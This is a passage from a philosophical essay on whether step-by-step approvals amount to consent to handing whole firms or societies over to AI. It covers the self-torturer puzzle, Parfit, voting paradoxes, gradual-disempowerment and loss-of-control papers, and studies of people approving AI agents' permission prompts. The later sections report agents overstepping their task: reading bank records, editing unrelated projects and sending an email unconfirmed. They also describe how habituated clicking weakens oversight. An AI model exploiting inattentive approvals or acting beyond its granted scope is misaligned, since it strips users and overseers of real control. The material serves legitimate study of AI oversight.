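The director remembered her earlier approvals, so she wasn't quite like the man who forgets. But each page described a single change as if it were the only one, so an owner who relied on the pages would have been partly in the forgetful man's position. That makes it less fair to call her irrational, but it doesn't narrow the gap in what she consented to.

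It is hard to tell when the permission applies. White imagines someone writing an article near a power station that has begun to leak radiation. She could finish it just as well at home, so it would be absurd for her to stay merely because working now is part of her project. But if people must do whatever helps one of their projects without hurting another, the self-torturer must apparently take the money every week. Portmore similarly objects that the account can be used to judge a whole series of choices, but not to decide whether the self-torturer may advance this week.

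### Whether the puzzle is only a sorites

Tenenbaum and Raffman deny that the self-torturer's problem is just a sorites paradox. They say he is asking at each setting whether a little more pain is worth the money, not looking for the last bearable pain. Elson answers that this comparison can produce its own sorites paradox.

He starts by making the case precise. In his model, money adds 5 units of value at each setting, and the harm from pain grows by about a third each time, so the total value at setting $n$ is roughly

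$$U(n) \approx 5n - 1.33^n$$

Going from setting 9 to 10 adds a little over 4 units of pain and gains him 5, so it is worth doing. Going from 10 to 11 adds nearly 6 units of pain, so he should stop at 10. By setting 16 he is worse off than when he started. Someone who maximises value in this model would not end up in agony, because not every step is an improvement.

People's actual preferences are less exact, so the peak spreads into a range where it is unclear which setting is best. It seems incredible that further steps stop being worth taking at any particular setting in that range, so every step seems worth taking. Elson argues that this reasoning relies on a tolerance principle again, and that the principle is false. In Elson's view, the man should stop somewhere in the range, and it doesn't matter where. Elson admits that this leaves open what to say if the steps really are imperceptible,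 and that nobody has yet given a complete account.

If he is right, an owner who ends up worse off can't truthfully say that every handover was an improvement. At least one was a mistake by her own standards, though it may be impossible to say which. The vendor also can't defend the total by saying that each step served her interests.

Elson also distinguishes wanting a thing outright from wanting more of it. His example of wanting a thing outright is a shepherd who wants a cairn, a pile of stones that marks a path. If it takes 15 stones at half an hour each and he has ten hours, he should rest for two and a half hours and then start. Once it is too late to finish, the wish for a cairn gives him no reason to move another stone. The self-torturer's wish for less pain is different because the next setting makes things worse however far he has gone.

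An owner might want to be the one who runs the firm, or she might want as much control as she can get. If she wants to run the firm, then once she no longer does, that wish gives her no reason to keep the monthly reports, and she may approve the last handovers out of resignation. If she wants as much control as she can get, she has a reason to refuse every further handover, so when she approves one, we learn more from her approval about how she weighs control against convenience. The vendor can't tell from her signatures which of the two she wants.

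### Judging the series from the start

White thinks the self-torturer goes wrong by always comparing the next setting with the present one, so that his starting point keeps moving. On White's view, he may advance only if the step could have been part of a plan that was reasonable to adopt at the start. No reasonable plan goes from 0 to 1,000, so he must stop at some point, whether or not he ever made a plan.

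This makes options he can no longer choose relevant to what he should do now, which looks like dwelling on what can't be changed. White replies with an example. A man promises to bring home milk, goes for a beer, and comes out to find the nearest shop closed. If it had closed early, he could have gone home without the milk. As it is, he should walk to the shop further away, because he has to justify the whole sequence of going to the pub and then going home without milk. In the same way, the self-torturer who turns the dial from 399 to 400 has to justify going from 0 to 400.

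Of the proposed solutions, White's rule comes closest to supporting the claim that the director consented to the total. If she is answerable for handing over her firm by approving forty pages, the vendor may say that those approvals amount to consent to the whole. But the rule applies only to someone who knew enough at the outset to plan the series, and who knew or should have known that some plans would be unreasonable. It does not cover the director, because she did not know what was coming. An owner who has seen the full list of forty in advance is covered.

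Even for that owner, responsibility differs from consent. White holds people responsible for a course of action whether or not they intend it under that description, while consent depends on what a person was agreeing to. Somebody who keeps leaving her bicycle unlocked is partly responsible for losing it, but she hasn't permitted anyone to take it. An owner who saw the list and understood where it led probably did consent to most of the total, but because she agreed knowing this, not because she is responsible for the result.

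In *The real puzzle of the self-torturer* (2015), Andreou thinks it misleading to describe the puzzle as a series of rational choices that foreseeably leads to something worse than the start. Since the man's preferences form a circle, he can't rank a setting of 1,000 last, but he can still judge it by itself and find it terrible. Andreou draws on Raffman's suggestion that two patches of colour can seem to belong to the same category when people see them side by side, but to different categories when they judge each alone. The director made forty side-by-side comparisons. She might have judged the total quite differently if somebody had described it to her without mentioning the thirty-nine tasks before the last one.

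Portmore requires less planning than Quinn. The self-torturer may start with only a vague intention to stop well short of 1,000. He can wait to choose a reasonable stopping point, and resolve to keep to it, until going on without one would risk taking him past every reasonable stopping point. By this standard, the director's early approvals were fine. She needed to decide on a limit by about the twenty-fifth handover, while she could still take everything back. It would be harsh to blame her for missing that moment, since nothing on the page about suppliers' emails showed that the clerk might leave.

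### Irrational choices and valid consent

None of these solutions directly addresses whether the self-torturer's consent is valid. Valid consent doesn't require choosing well. If it did, any doctor or vendor who thought a person's preferences were inconsistent could set aside that person's refusals as well as their approvals.

Suppose the self-torturer reaches 1,000 and complains to the doctors who fitted the device. He chose badly, but he had tried the top settings, understood the terms and turned the dial himself. On most accounts he consented to being at 1,000, though on Hodges's contrastive view he consented only to being at 1,000 rather than 999. His best complaint is that he can't turn the dial back. If Sun is right that people can always revoke consent to what others do to their bodies, the doctors wrong him by refusing to switch off the current when they could.

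The director may be in the opposite position. Each of her approvals could have been entirely rational, given what she knew, without any of them being consent to the total. Showing that she chose sensibly would therefore not show that she consented to the total, and showing that she chose foolishly would not invalidate the approvals she gave.

It matters why somebody divides an offer into steps. If an experimenter offered the self-torturer ten million dollars to turn the dial straight to 1,000, he would refuse. The experimenter might then offer him the same thing in a thousand parts. That may be exploitation, but it hides nothing, because he can try the whole dial. A vendor who spreads a request over forty pages because he expects the owner to refuse it on one page is hiding the total from her. He also has good reason to believe that she does not want it. On Dougherty's evidential account,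 his expectation that she would refuse counts as evidence against reading her approvals as consent to the total.

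## When the principal is many people

The director was one person and she owned the firm, so anyone who wanted her consent to the total could have asked her and had an answer in five minutes. When a whole society hands decisions to AI, it is much harder to say whom to ask.

Suppose a company offers a free camera to each of the 200 households on a street. Every householder agrees to have one over her front door and lets the company's AI analyse the pictures. Together, the cameras let the company follow anybody from one end of the street to the other. But no householder could have consented to this tracking, because she had no say over the other 199 doors, and many of the people the company follows don't live on the street.

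In the director's case one person consented to forty things. On the street, the person changes each time as well. If $C_i(x)$ means "person $i$ consented to $x$", the record contains

$$C_1(h_1),\; C_2(h_2),\; \dots,\; C_{200}(h_{200})$$

and it does not contain $C_S(T)$, the consent of the street as a whole to the total. Agglomeration can't supply this even if it is a sound rule, because it only combines consents that the same person has given. Anyone who thinks the street consented has to get from the householders to the street, as well as from the cameras to the total.

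The company might answer that there was hardly anything to consent to, because each householder gave it a view of only a few metres of pavement, which does a passer-by no significant harm.

### The Harmless Torturers

Parfit (1984) attacks this kind of reasoning in a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* on what he calls mistakes in moral mathematics. His best-known example has two stages. In the first, the Bad Old Days, a thousand torturers each have one victim. Every victim starts the day in mild pain. Each torturer turns a switch on his victim's instrument a thousand times. The victim can't feel the effect of any single turn, but by the end he is in severe pain.

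Then the torturers change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand instruments. Every switch still turns a thousand times, so the victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit calls them the Harmless Torturers and holds that each acts just as wrongly as he did in the Bad Old Days.

Parfit offers two explanations of why each Harmless Torturer acts wrongly. The first is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, because a person can mind it slightly more without being aware of the change. Each torturer then adds a tiny amount of suffering to a thousand people, which adds up to as much as the torturer used to inflict on one. Parfit believes this, but many people find the idea of unnoticeable pain absurd, so they have to say that no Harmless Torturer harms anyone. His second explanation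 is for them. It says that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

A simpler case supports the principle. Two people shoot Parfit at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter changes the outcome, given what the other does, but it would be ridiculous to conclude that neither does anything wrong.

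The two explanations give different answers when only one torturer turns up for work. By chance, the victims are already in about as much pain as five hundred turns would have caused, and he presses his button once. He has the same effect as on any other day, but he is no longer part of a group that is torturing anyone. Parfit is inclined to think that he acts wrongly but knows many people who disagree, so he prefers to base his argument on what groups do together.

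Parfit limits the group responsible for a harm to the smallest set of people who could have prevented it by all acting differently. The principle therefore doesn't blame everyone with some connection to the harm, and unrelated people can't be added to the group. In the version that covers the torturers, each torturer must also know the facts and believe that enough of the others will join in.

### Whether somebody must make a difference

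In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) tries to reach the same verdicts without judging anyone by what a group does. He is defending consequentialism, the view that an act's results determine whether it is right, and he needs each act to have some result.

In many cases, he thinks, most acts make no difference but one of them makes a large one. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most customers have no effect on how many chickens suffer on the farm, while one customer in every 25 causes another 25 to suffer. A customer who doesn't know where she comes in the count should expect her purchase to add

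$$\frac{1}{25} \times 25 = 1$$

chicken's suffering, the same as if the butcher ordered them singly.

The case of the torturers is harder for Kagan, because no single turn of a switch seems to have even a small chance of making a noticeable difference. He replies that such a case is impossible. Like Chappell on the self-torturer, he argues that if every step felt exactly like the one before, the last would feel like the first. But he concludes that the victim must be able to notice at least one of the steps, because the victim's answer to whether he is in pain has to change from no to yes at some point. The first change may be only a slight hesitation.

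Kagan's argument requires only that one step make a perceptible difference, and he says in a note that it does not answer the sorites paradox. A pile of sand may first look different at one step and become a heap at another. Likewise, even if some householder's camera must make a noticeable difference to what the company can do, that camera need not be the one that gives the company control of the street.

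Nefsky denies that every case contains a trigger. When villagers overfish a lake, there may be no sharp boundary between a fish population that can replenish itself and one that can't, in which case no single fish caught takes the population across it. In *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), Nefsky says that some acts have no chance of making a difference, and that others have a chance too tiny to matter for practical purposes. Gunnemyr, a philosopher who has re-examined the exchange, thinks Nefsky found serious faults in Kagan's argument without showing that its conclusion is false. He adds that a threshold may exist that nobody can perceive, and that crossing it may do no harm that counts if only perceptible differences matter.

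Part of this dispute comes from treating an outcome as all or nothing. The lake's capacity to recover presumably comes in degrees, and so does a society's ability to manage without AI, so each contribution may reduce that capacity slightly even if no single contribution eliminates it. Other losses happen at a threshold, as when a bank closes its last staffed branch in a town because too few customers use it. A customer who moves her affairs to an AI assistant is very unlikely to cause the closure, but if the branch closes, the people who never switched lose it too.

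Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, also doubts that Parfit's appeal to groups is enough. In one example, ten thousand people each have a pint of water that they can pour into a cart for ten thousand thirsty men in the desert. Each pint gives each man about one more drop. If you tell one of them that she should add her pint to do her part, she can ask how adding a useless pint counts as doing a part. And if doing her part only means showing solidarity, she could keep the water and show it by holding up a banner. Nefsky thinks an act can help bring about a result without being what makes the difference, and that an adequate answer has to show how.

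### Millions of users who each cede a little

Suppose ten million people let the same AI system choose which news they read. Each person hands over only her own choice of news and gets a better selection than she had before. Together they have let one system decide what most of a country hears about, and no single person could have changed that by refusing.

They are less like the torturers than like the fishermen in another of Parfit's cases, who each take a few more fish than they should and ruin the lake for everyone, including themselves. Parfit also describes commuters who drive because it is quicker than the bus. A driver might save himself a few minutes while delaying a hundred other people by twenty seconds each, more than half an hour in total. Every driver in the jam thinks each delay he causes is too trivial to matter.

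If Parfit is right, none of the ten million can excuse herself just because her contribution was small. But few of them are likely to be acting wrongly by his standard, since it applies to people who know what they are doing together. Most users don't know how many others use the same system or what their combined use leads to. The company that runs the system does know, so it would have more trouble excusing itself.

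Parfit's principle can show that contributing to a total is wrong, but it doesn't settle whether anyone consented to that total, because people can wrongly contribute to something with or without consenting to it. The torturers' choices, for example, are not evidence that the victims consented. Contribution is easier to mistake for consent in the case of the news readers, because the people who contribute are also the people affected. But a driver stuck in traffic has contributed to the jam without consenting to it. He may have less right to complain than the passengers on the bus, but that doesn't mean he consented.

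Parfit's examples do help the critic of the total, because they show that "None of us handed over anything that matters" can be true of each person separately but false of the group. So the company on the street can't argue that there was nothing to consent to. Whether its total needed consent depends on whose claims it affects. A reader can waive her own claim to choose what she reads, but not her neighbour's. If anyone has a claim that no single system should select a country's news, ten million readers have not waived it by choosing their own settings.

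### Votes that pass what nobody voted for

Groups can consent if they have a way of deciding. A residents' association could have voted on the cameras as a system, which is roughly the two-stage arrangement O'Neill suggests for genetic databases. But a group that votes on each handover can miss the total as the director did, and also in ways that one person can't.

Suppose a three-member town council votes on whether to let an AI set the construction budget, choose the contractors, and inspect their work.

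| Councillor | Set the budget | Choose contractors | Inspect the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | yes | yes | no |
| Ben | yes | no | yes |
| Cleo | no | yes | yes |
| Result | passes 2–1 | passes 2–1 | passes 2–1 |

The AI now does all three jobs, including checking the work of contractors it picked. No councillor voted for that.

Steven Brams, Marc Kilgour and William Zwicker named this sort of result the paradox of multiple elections in 1998. When people vote item by item, the winning combination can be the one that the fewest voters chose. Suppose thirteen councillors vote on three handovers. Three councillors vote for each possible pair, which accounts for nine. Three more each vote for a different single handover, and the last votes against all three. Each handover passes by seven votes to six, so the council gets all three, the only combination that no councillor voted for. Brams,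 Kilgour and Zwicker also found a real case in California, where voters decided a long list of propositions and no voter was on the winning side of every one.

Requiring larger majorities doesn't prevent this. If forty people vote on forty handovers and each objects to a different one, every handover passes by 39 votes to one, but nobody has voted for all of them.

The ballots don't indicate whether the council would accept or reject the total. Ada may have voted against AI inspections only because she likes the present inspector, and she may still prefer all three handovers to none. If Ben and Cleo also prefer all three to none, despite the items they opposed, the council would vote unanimously for the whole package over the old arrangements.

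A council acts through its procedure, so it can consent to things that some of its members voted against. Otherwise majority rule would be pointless. A defender of the total could reply that the council is the principal and its members' opinions therefore don't matter. That is true, but the council is still in the same position as the director, because it has approved $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ but not $T$. Many legislatures vote on a bill as a whole after voting on its amendments, which they would have no reason to do if a majority for each part guaranteed a majority for the result.

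### What a veto cannot prevent

Giving every council member a veto would have blocked all three handovers, since each had one opponent. But a veto on each item works only when people object to individual items. Suppose all three councillors would be happy with any two of the handovers but would refuse to have all three, because they want a human somewhere in the process.

If the councillors vote on three separate ballots on the same evening and consider each question on its own, they will approve all three handovers unanimously, because none of them minds an AI that only sets budgets, only chooses contractors or only inspects buildings. Yet they all object to an AI that does all three. Asking about combinations would reveal this only if one question covered all three tasks together. The councillors would also unanimously approve each of the three pairs, so a vendor who conscientiously listed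 every pair would still miss the objection. This is the two-world model with one more task.

More cautious councillors might see the danger and each vote against one handover. If they all vote against the same one, they get what they want. But they might each choose a different one. If any councillor can veto a handover, none would then pass, although everybody wanted two of them. Under majority rule, their ballots would be the ones in the table, and all three handovers would pass even though each councillor had voted against one to prevent that.

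They could avoid the difficulty by voting on the handovers one after another. Once two had passed, everyone would refuse the third. The director had this advantage, since she always knew which tasks the AI already had, but a society usually lacks it. The treasury may let an AI set budgets while the procurement office lets it choose contractors and the building inspectorate lets it check their work, in the same year and with none of them deciding about the others. Each body might decide its own part responsibly. Most handovers in a society also don't go through a public body.

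### Handovers that nobody votes on

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose their influence over society through such scattered decisions, even if no AI systems seize power or coordinate to get it. The paper argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. A company that needs workers has to offer them something, and so does a state that depends on their taxes.

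Kulveit and colleagues call this dependence implicit alignment, and they think it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen what happens without it. If AI does most of the work, the dependence weakens. The deliberate methods weaken too, because a strike doesn't threaten an employer who doesn't need the strikers, and people without wages have less to spend on what they approve of.

Competition pushes firms and governments to hand more over to AI, because those that resist fall behind those that don't. A firm that insists on human oversight will be slower and more expensive than a rival that doesn't. A firm can copy an AI system as soon as it has the computers to run it, while a person needs years of training, and the employer must pay payroll taxes and at least the minimum wage. People also stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which makes those jobs harder to fill and gives employers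 another reason to automate them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that different areas of society put pressure on each other, which makes it harder to use strength in one to protect another, for example by passing laws to keep people in work. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit on influencing legislators and public opinion, and the resulting changes in law and opinion help them replace more people. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens think, and AI could also give it more influence over what they think.

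By the end of the process, people can no longer direct resources or affect what happens. They might still live comfortably in an economy that grows quickly but mostly serves purposes unrelated to them. Or they might be unable to afford land and energy that AI systems can use more profitably. Kulveit and colleagues think this could amount to an existential catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

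All this is an argument about incentives. By their own figures, labour's share of American income has stayed about the same for over a century, so the decline they fear would mostly be in the future.

If this account of the mechanism is right, society can be handed over without anybody deciding to do it. A firm decides about a department, a ministry about its casework, and a customer about an app. Each choice may have someone's consent, but none of them is a choice about the overall outcome. Competition also weakens these consents as evidence, because the later ones come from people who can no longer realistically refuse. Rawls had a similar worry about fair agreements in general.

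The person who approves a handover may also not be the one who loses influence through it. When the director let the AI answer suppliers' emails, the purchasing clerk lost the influence that came from being needed. On the street of cameras, each householder at least consented to her own part. In the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, many people lose their share of influence through handovers that somebody else approved, so the record may not even show that they consented to losing it.

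### Who could consent for everyone

A council that notices the problem can vote on the handovers as a whole. But humanity has no parliament whose majority binds everyone and no office that could sign on its behalf. The United Nations can speak for governments only as far as they let it.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) explains why this matters for control as well as consent. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Individuals can have control, and so can groups that have some way of settling on goals. A group can lose control completely by being unable to "come together" to choose any goals. Chin and colleagues also hold that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI disrupts things so much that nobody achieves their goals.

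A group that can't jointly set a goal can't jointly consent to something either, so there may be nobody who could give $C_S(T)$ when $S$ is humanity. If so, the claim that humanity has chosen to rely on AI is at best a summary of many separate choices.

Critics of AI shouldn't put too much weight on the fact that humanity never consented to the total handover. Humanity never consented to the printing press or the motor car either, and most people don't think this alone made them illegitimate. If a total needs the consent of a body that doesn't exist, every large change in history has lacked it. Opponents of the total handover still have to show what is wrong with it, as in the dispute over Nozick's principle. They could argue about harm, as Parfit does, or name the people whose claims the handover overrides.

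Smaller groups do have someone to ask. Chin and colleagues stress that control is always relative to somebody and to a level of goals, so one group can control a situation that another has lost control of. A parliament can decide how much its country will let AI run, and that decision has as much authority as its other laws. But it can't decide for people abroad, who may depend on the same few systems.

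### Whether people would notice and respond

The most natural objection to gradual disempowerment is that people would see it coming. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of self-described rough notes, argues that a slow process gives people time to understand it and, with help from capable AI, to respond far better than they could today. Everyone would also have stronger reasons to stop it as things got worse. A sudden seizure of power by AI or a small group would give people no such chance to respond, so the notes recommend working on those dangers first.

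Another complaint in the notes is that Kulveit and colleagues never say concretely how the people in charge would lose power. If workers stop earning wages, income goes to whoever owns the machines, and people own them. Governments could tax any income that AI systems earned. The leaders of a few powerful countries and companies deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, and they could ask truthful AI advisers where things were heading. On this view, a few people will probably end up with most of the power unless AI systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their users don't share. According to the notes, a world in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

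That may be right about who would end up with power, but it does little to show that people consented. Someone who has lost her say to a few owners of AI companies has no more agreed to the total handover than someone who has lost it to AI systems.

The point about time is a good one as long as people can still act on what they notice. By the end of the second year, the director no longer could. Kulveit and colleagues expect a similar loss on a larger scale, because the process weakens the laws, wages and public debate that people would use to respond. The notes sketch a version in which people come to prefer AI that plays down the risks, and treat warnings as attacks on their status, but describe it as only possibly plausible.

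According to the notes, handing decisions to well-aligned AI might be very good, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. If so, refusing could be a serious mistake, but the benefits of a handover have no bearing on whether anyone agreed to it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that gradual scenarios are "insufficiently sociologically specified", because they describe a society sliding into catastrophe while hardly anyone resists. The feedback in these scenarios only makes matters worse, whereas in real societies one movement provokes another, and people respond to what they believe about a technology as well as to what it does. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, and widespread fear of AI could change its course long before the fear turned out to be justified. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the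 upheaval that the mere approach of very advanced AI might cause. He expects futures that branch and reverse, and approvingly quotes a historian's image of technology as an open door that people still have to decide to walk through.

Jedlička's criticism is mainly about whether the slide is likely, but it bears on consent too. If people do fight over AI, there will be strikes, elections and laws, and so moments of decision after all, some of which could produce real collective consent or refusal. A strike that fails produces neither, and if the strikers then go quietly back to work, their silence is weak evidence of what they would permit. Even a clear vote would probably cover only the use of AI that had made people angry that year. A country might approve AI in hospitals by referendum after a fair campaign, then take up schools the following spring, without ever voting on the total.

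## How people decide when asked one step at a time

The example used a director who read every page before she approved it, since nobody would expect forty careless approvals to amount to consent to the total. Real users of AI agents are often less careful, and several studies from 2026 measure how they decide when requests reach them one at a time.

Most of the figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing software, which edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, the user gets a prompt to approve or refuse a command before it runs. Such an approval is much smaller than one of the director's handovers. But a user can also permanently approve a whole class of commands, which is a handover.

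### Prompts and plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a post on why the company was replacing the prompts with an automated check. An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Most prompts are for safe, routine commands, so a careful user would approve nearly all of them too. Anthropic still thinks such a high rate means many people click without reading.

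Claude Code sometimes presents a plan for a job before starting. Users reject 39% of those plans, thirteen times the rate at which they reject single commands. A critic might conclude that people who approve every step would often refuse the total.

We can't conclude from this that people refuse as a whole what they approve in pieces, because plans and prompts differ in kind. A plan comes at the start, when changing it takes almost no effort, and rejecting it may only mean "do it another way". A programmer who turns down a plan for a login page presumably still wants a login page. A prompt comes in the middle of a job she has already agreed to. Testing the conclusion would require offering people the same work both ways, which Anthropic did not do. A plan also covers only one job, and no one showed these users a list of everything the agent could by now do on their computers and asked whether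 they agreed to it.

### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic has more direct evidence that people don't read prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous would run even if the tester approved it. The vendor recorded whether each tester did.

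When asked to approve a command, 143 testers (13.6%) refused. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused six that it would have allowed.

The testers did worse as their sessions went on, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But they missed more than four in five even early on, so fatigue during the session can't be the main explanation for the misses. Professional testers may have brought the habit of clicking through prompts from their jobs.

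Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product that also makes the agent easier to leave running for hours. The testers were not working in their own projects, so they were probably less careful than people whose own files were at risk, but knowing that they were being evaluated should have made them more careful. The 13.6% is therefore a poor guide to how often programmers catch dangerous commands at work, though only a very large correction would make it reassuring.

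People did better in an independent study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. One group had to approve or refuse every action. It refused about 60% of the actions that went beyond the tasks, several times the rate at which Anthropic's testers stopped actions they might have wanted to stop. But the group had only 18 decisions to make, each described in plain English.

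An action can also go beyond the task without being dangerous. Thirty of the 34 people in that group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which was not part of the task, while only seven let it post publicly that they were travelling. Someone who reads that the agent plans to call the airport and allows it because it seems like a good idea has consented to the call. Some of the 40% may be consent of this kind.

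Rough arithmetic shows how little an outsider can learn from a click. Suppose users approve 97% of ordinary prompts and, like Anthropic's testers, 86.4% of dangerous ones. Then an approval is only

$$\frac{0.97}{0.864} \approx 1.12$$

times as likely when the command is ordinary as when it is dangerous. After 50 prompts the ratio falls to about 1.02. The two rates come from different groups of people, so these numbers only illustrate the point, but a ratio close to 1 means that the approval is hardly evidence of anything. Forty such approvals may be no better than one, because the same habit could account for all of them.

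Approving a step without reading it undermines consent to that step as well as to the total. Millum and Bromwich require people to understand what they are being asked to consent to, and somebody who clicks without reading doesn't. Dougherty's evidential account focuses on the evidence available to the person who relies on the consent. Anthropic has published evidence that many of its users' approvals don't reflect a decision, so it would have trouble relying on a click as proof of what a user meant to permit.

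### Rules that stop the prompts

Users who tire of prompts can switch many of them off. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands (typed instructions to a computer) run without a prompt. Anthropic says that 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% had rules for programs such as Python that allow almost as much, because a Python script can do nearly anything its user can. The share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Among all users, 62% had at some point turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

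A small approval can permit much more than the person had in mind. For example, a woman who has approved four harmless Python scripts in a row might write a rule that lets an AI agent run Python without asking her. She is probably thinking of more scripts like those four, but the rule also lets the agent run a script that deletes her files. People consent to things as they describe them, so it is doubtful that she consented to the deletion, even though the software will allow it.

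Some people who stop approving each action still pay attention. In another Anthropic study, summarised in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, experienced users let the agent work without approval more often than new users did, but they also interrupted it more often. Some had apparently switched from checking actions beforehand to watching the agent work. Anthropic describes the change as a steady accumulation of trust, in text that appears in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026). It adds that the product started everyone on manual approval at the time, so some users may only have been changing the settings to what they preferred.

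Yan's participants were much less willing to decide in advance. Before the simulated day began, 35 of them set a standing rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and for 114 of the 140 rules they chose "ask", which left the decision until each case came up.

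Participants who had set rules approved two-thirds of the actions that went beyond the tasks, against 40% in the group that had no rules. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead, 133 had a person's explicit approval. Perhaps setting rules made people feel that the important limits were already in place. The two groups are not fully comparable, because participants with rules saw a prompt only where their own rule required one, and Yan added people to their group after random assignment to the three groups had ended. Participants in every group reported a high degree of control, so feeling in control did not mean they had stopped many actions.

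### What users say about their own approvals

Software practitioners report the same habits, though they describe them more favorably. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, about a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but found that the requests were all similar and "stopped caring". Another, who had three hours left to deliver some work, didn't read any of the requests.

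Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may come from fatigue or a deadline, and that software should not treat it as a lasting preference. The same caution applies if the director's vendor cites her forty approvals as proof of what she wants. Her approvals are better evidence than most because she read her pages, but a vendor with a hundred customers can't easily tell which of them also read theirs.

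In the survey, 77% of practitioners said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete something or to gain extra privileges. This is a good way to catch a request that looks dangerous by itself, but it is much less useful against a combination like the director's, in which choosing suppliers, paying them and reporting on them each look like ordinary office work.

The limits people do set may also be wider than they realise. One interviewee asked an agent to change one project but gave it access to the whole workspace, and it changed other projects too.

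Students new to agents wanted more confirmation for at least some actions. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, gave 20 computer-science undergraduates five everyday tasks to do with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. One task was to write and send an email to a professor, which the agent sent without showing it to the student first. All 20 students named the missing confirmation as the riskiest part of the task, although most thought the email was adequate or good. One admitted telling the agent to send it but still thought it should have waited.

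Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret, meaning regret that the agent acted without asking again, even if it acted well. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students' wish for the agent to ask first averaged 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks. The lowest score was for identifying which file to hand in for a grade, which the researchers had designed as the highest-stakes task. The student could still check that answer before acting on it, but couldn't take back an email that a professor had received. The tasks differed in several ways, so the study can't show which difference mattered.

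The students wanted to be asked about an email just before it was sent, but weren't, while many Claude Code users hardly look at the questions they get. These findings are compatible, because the students wanted one question about one email. It is unclear whether they would still read the preview of a fiftieth email. They were also a small group from one subject at one university.

### Small requests and slow changes

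Psychologists studied requests that grow by stages long before AI agents existed. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser reported the classic experiments in *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966). They telephoned housewives in Palo Alto, California, and asked some of them a few questions about the soap they used. Three days later they asked whether five or six men could spend two hours going through the cupboards to list every household product. Of the women who had answered the questions first, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of those who heard only the large request.

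In their second experiment, callers asked some residents to display a small sign about safe driving. Two weeks later, 76% of that group agreed to have a large "Drive Carefully" billboard on their front lawn. Only 17% agreed when the billboard was the first request.

Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect, and later studies found it to be weaker than these results suggest. *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (Beaman, Cole and colleagues, 1983) pooled those studies and found a small average effect, with nearly half of them finding no effect or the opposite one. *When Manipulation Backfires* (Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger, 1999) found that a small request can make people less willing to agree to a large one if the same person makes it immediately afterwards. The effect therefore explains the 97% poorly, since each Claude Code prompt comes from the same program, often moments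 after the last. Habituation, or growing inattention to a repeated signal, fits better. The foot-in-the-door effect is more plausible for the director, whose handovers were usually weeks apart.

But the researchers did eventually ask Palo Alto residents to accept the billboard, and a resident who agreed could have refused, however much the small sign had influenced her. Nobody ever asked the director for the total. These experiments therefore can't show that people consent to a total by agreeing to small steps. They do give a reason to be careful about a "yes" to the total from someone who has already taken most of the steps, because some of that willingness may come from the steps themselves.

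In *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed* (2009), Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman studied people in a position closer to the director's. Participants approved or rejected other people's estimates of the money in jars of coins. They were more likely to accept inflated estimates if the inflation had grown gradually than if it had appeared all at once. Gino and Bazerman attribute this at least partly to people not noticing slow change. Each estimate looked acceptable next to the one before, as each of the director's pages did.

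The finding needs independent support because Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after concluding that she had committed research misconduct, which she denies. The 2009 paper was not one of the four in that case. Even if its result holds, the watchdogs were supposed to protect the true value of the coins in a jar, but there is no correct amount of control for an owner to hand over. If an owner doesn't notice a gradual change, that is a reason to doubt that she agreed to where it led, but it doesn't show that she would have objected.

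### The change of default

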